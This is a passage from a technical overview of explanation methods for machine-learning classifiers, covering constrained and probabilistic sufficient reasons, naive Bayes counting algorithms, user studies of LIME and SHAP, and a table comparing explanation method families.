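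Necessary reasons, which identify what would have to change to reverse a decision, became longer. For boosted trees on the adult data, the shortest grew from 1.1 features to 2.1. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, changing a man's marital status to "married" reverses the prediction, but the rules don't allow a married man whose relationship is "not in family". Both features have to change together, which makes the advice more realistic.

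On these small models, finding an exact reason took less than 0.2 seconds on average, with or without the rules. LIME was slower for all three types of model, and SHAP was faster only for boosted trees. Extracting the rules took at most 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 data sets.

The main drawback is that a rule can be wrong, because a combination missing from the training data may be rare rather than impossible. On new data, the average rule was right for about 99% of cases, but the program extracted almost 2,000 rules per data set. A real person could therefore easily break at least one, and the guarantee would then not apply to that person. Yu and colleagues' software lists the rules that each explanation relies on, so users can check whether the rules make sense.

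### Allowing a few exceptions

Another solution is to keep all the inputs but accept some exceptions. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of features $S$ for which

$$\Pr\big(f(\mathbf{X}) = f(\mathbf{v}) \mid \mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{v}_S\big) \ge \delta$$

When $\delta = 1$ and every input can occur, this is the exact condition. When $\delta = 0.95$, it resembles an anchor, except that a program calculates the probability from the model itself instead of estimating it from queries.

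*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) works through an example with a naive Bayes classifier that has five yes/no features. Features 1, 2 and 5 form a sufficient reason. If we drop feature 2, the prediction stays the same for seven of the eight matching inputs, or 87.5%. If we drop feature 1 instead, it stays the same for 75%, and if we keep only feature 1, for 56%. With a threshold of $\delta = 0.85$, the explanation therefore shrinks from three features to two.

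For a naive Bayes classifier, a program can count the matching inputs without listing them. It rounds the features' weights, shifts them to positive whole numbers and reverses their order, so that a small total supports the prediction. Let $C(k, r)$ be the number of ways to set the first $k$ features with a total weight of at most $r$. Then

$$C(k, r) = \sum_i C(k-1,\, r - w_k^i)$$

where $w_k^i$ is the weight of the $i$-th value of feature $k$. If $S$ fixes a feature, the sum includes only that feature's actual value. The table of counts gets larger as the weights keep more decimal places, but rounding to four places didn't reduce accuracy in the experiments.

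Finding the shortest probabilistic reason is harder because adding a feature can lower the probability. For the rejected applicant who has only the grades, if we fix just the lack of work experience, the classifier rejects seven of the eight matching combinations, or 87.5%. If we also fix the grades, it rejects three of four, or 75%. An algorithm that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop before it reaches the shortest reason.

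Probabilistic reasons can be much shorter than exact ones. In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022), probabilistic reasons for naive Bayes classifiers with $\delta = 0.95$ averaged 5.1 and 5.3 features on two mushroom data sets, about half as many as exact ones. Sufficient reasons averaged 12 features on two chess data sets. Decision trees also allow efficient algorithms. For models in general, though, *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) says that even checking whether a set of features qualifies takes too much computation to be practical.

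These probabilities usually give every input equal weight, so a reason with a stated precision of 95% may hold for far fewer than 95% of real cases, or for more. A learned distribution is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on how well that distribution matches the population. Constraints avoid this problem because they only exclude inputs and don't require an estimate of how common the remaining ones are.

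### What people do with the explanations

The user studies compare only some of these methods. The small studies of Anchors and LIMETREE compared LIME with rules and trees, and others cover SHAP and global explanations.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP explanations and whether they could predict the model's behaviour on new cases. SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the decision boundary. People predicted the model's behaviour better after seeing explanations of misclassified cases and of counterfactuals, especially with LIME. The choice of cases to explain may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

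*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of a whole model. People who saw the global explanations made more mistakes in selecting the important features, mostly by mixing up features related to cholesterol. Many preferred the longer global explanations even when they didn't fully understand them, so preference is a poor substitute for testing understanding.

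None of these studies included sufficient reasons, so they don't show whether a guarantee helps people make better decisions. Long reasons are unlikely to help much unless software answers questions about them.

### The families side by side

The table compares the main methods. "Queries" means that a method needs only the black box's outputs for chosen inputs.

| Method | Access needed | Scope | Guarantee | Main cost | Question it answers |
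|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear surrogate (LIME, SHAP) | Queries | One prediction | None about the decision; SHAP values add up to the difference from a baseline | Results depend on the neighbourhood or baseline | How much does each feature contribute to this output? |
| Local rule (Anchors) | Queries and a distribution to sample from | One prediction and other inputs that match the rule | High precision on the chosen distribution, with high probability | Precision may be much lower on other distributions | What almost always keeps this decision in place? |
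| Global surrogate (tree or rules) | Queries and representative inputs | Whole model | None, but users can measure fidelity | Errors in small groups | How does the model behave in general? |
| Learned Bayesian network (LINDA-BN) | Queries | One prediction | None | Unknown fidelity and arrows that are easy to misread | Which features are associated with the prediction near this case? |
| Compiled Bayesian network classifier | The network's graph and tables | Whole model and single decisions | Same decision for every input | Time and memory; loses the probabilities | What fixes or reverses this decision, and does the classifier always obey a given rule? |
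| Exact reasons from a solver | A logical translation of the model | One prediction | Holds for every input, or every input that satisfies the constraints | Long reasons and slow searches on large models | Which features are certain to fix this decision? |
| Probabilistic sufficient reasons | The model's internals and a distribution | One prediction | A calculated minimum precision | Counting inputs and choosing a distribution | Which shorter set of features nearly always fixes this decision? |
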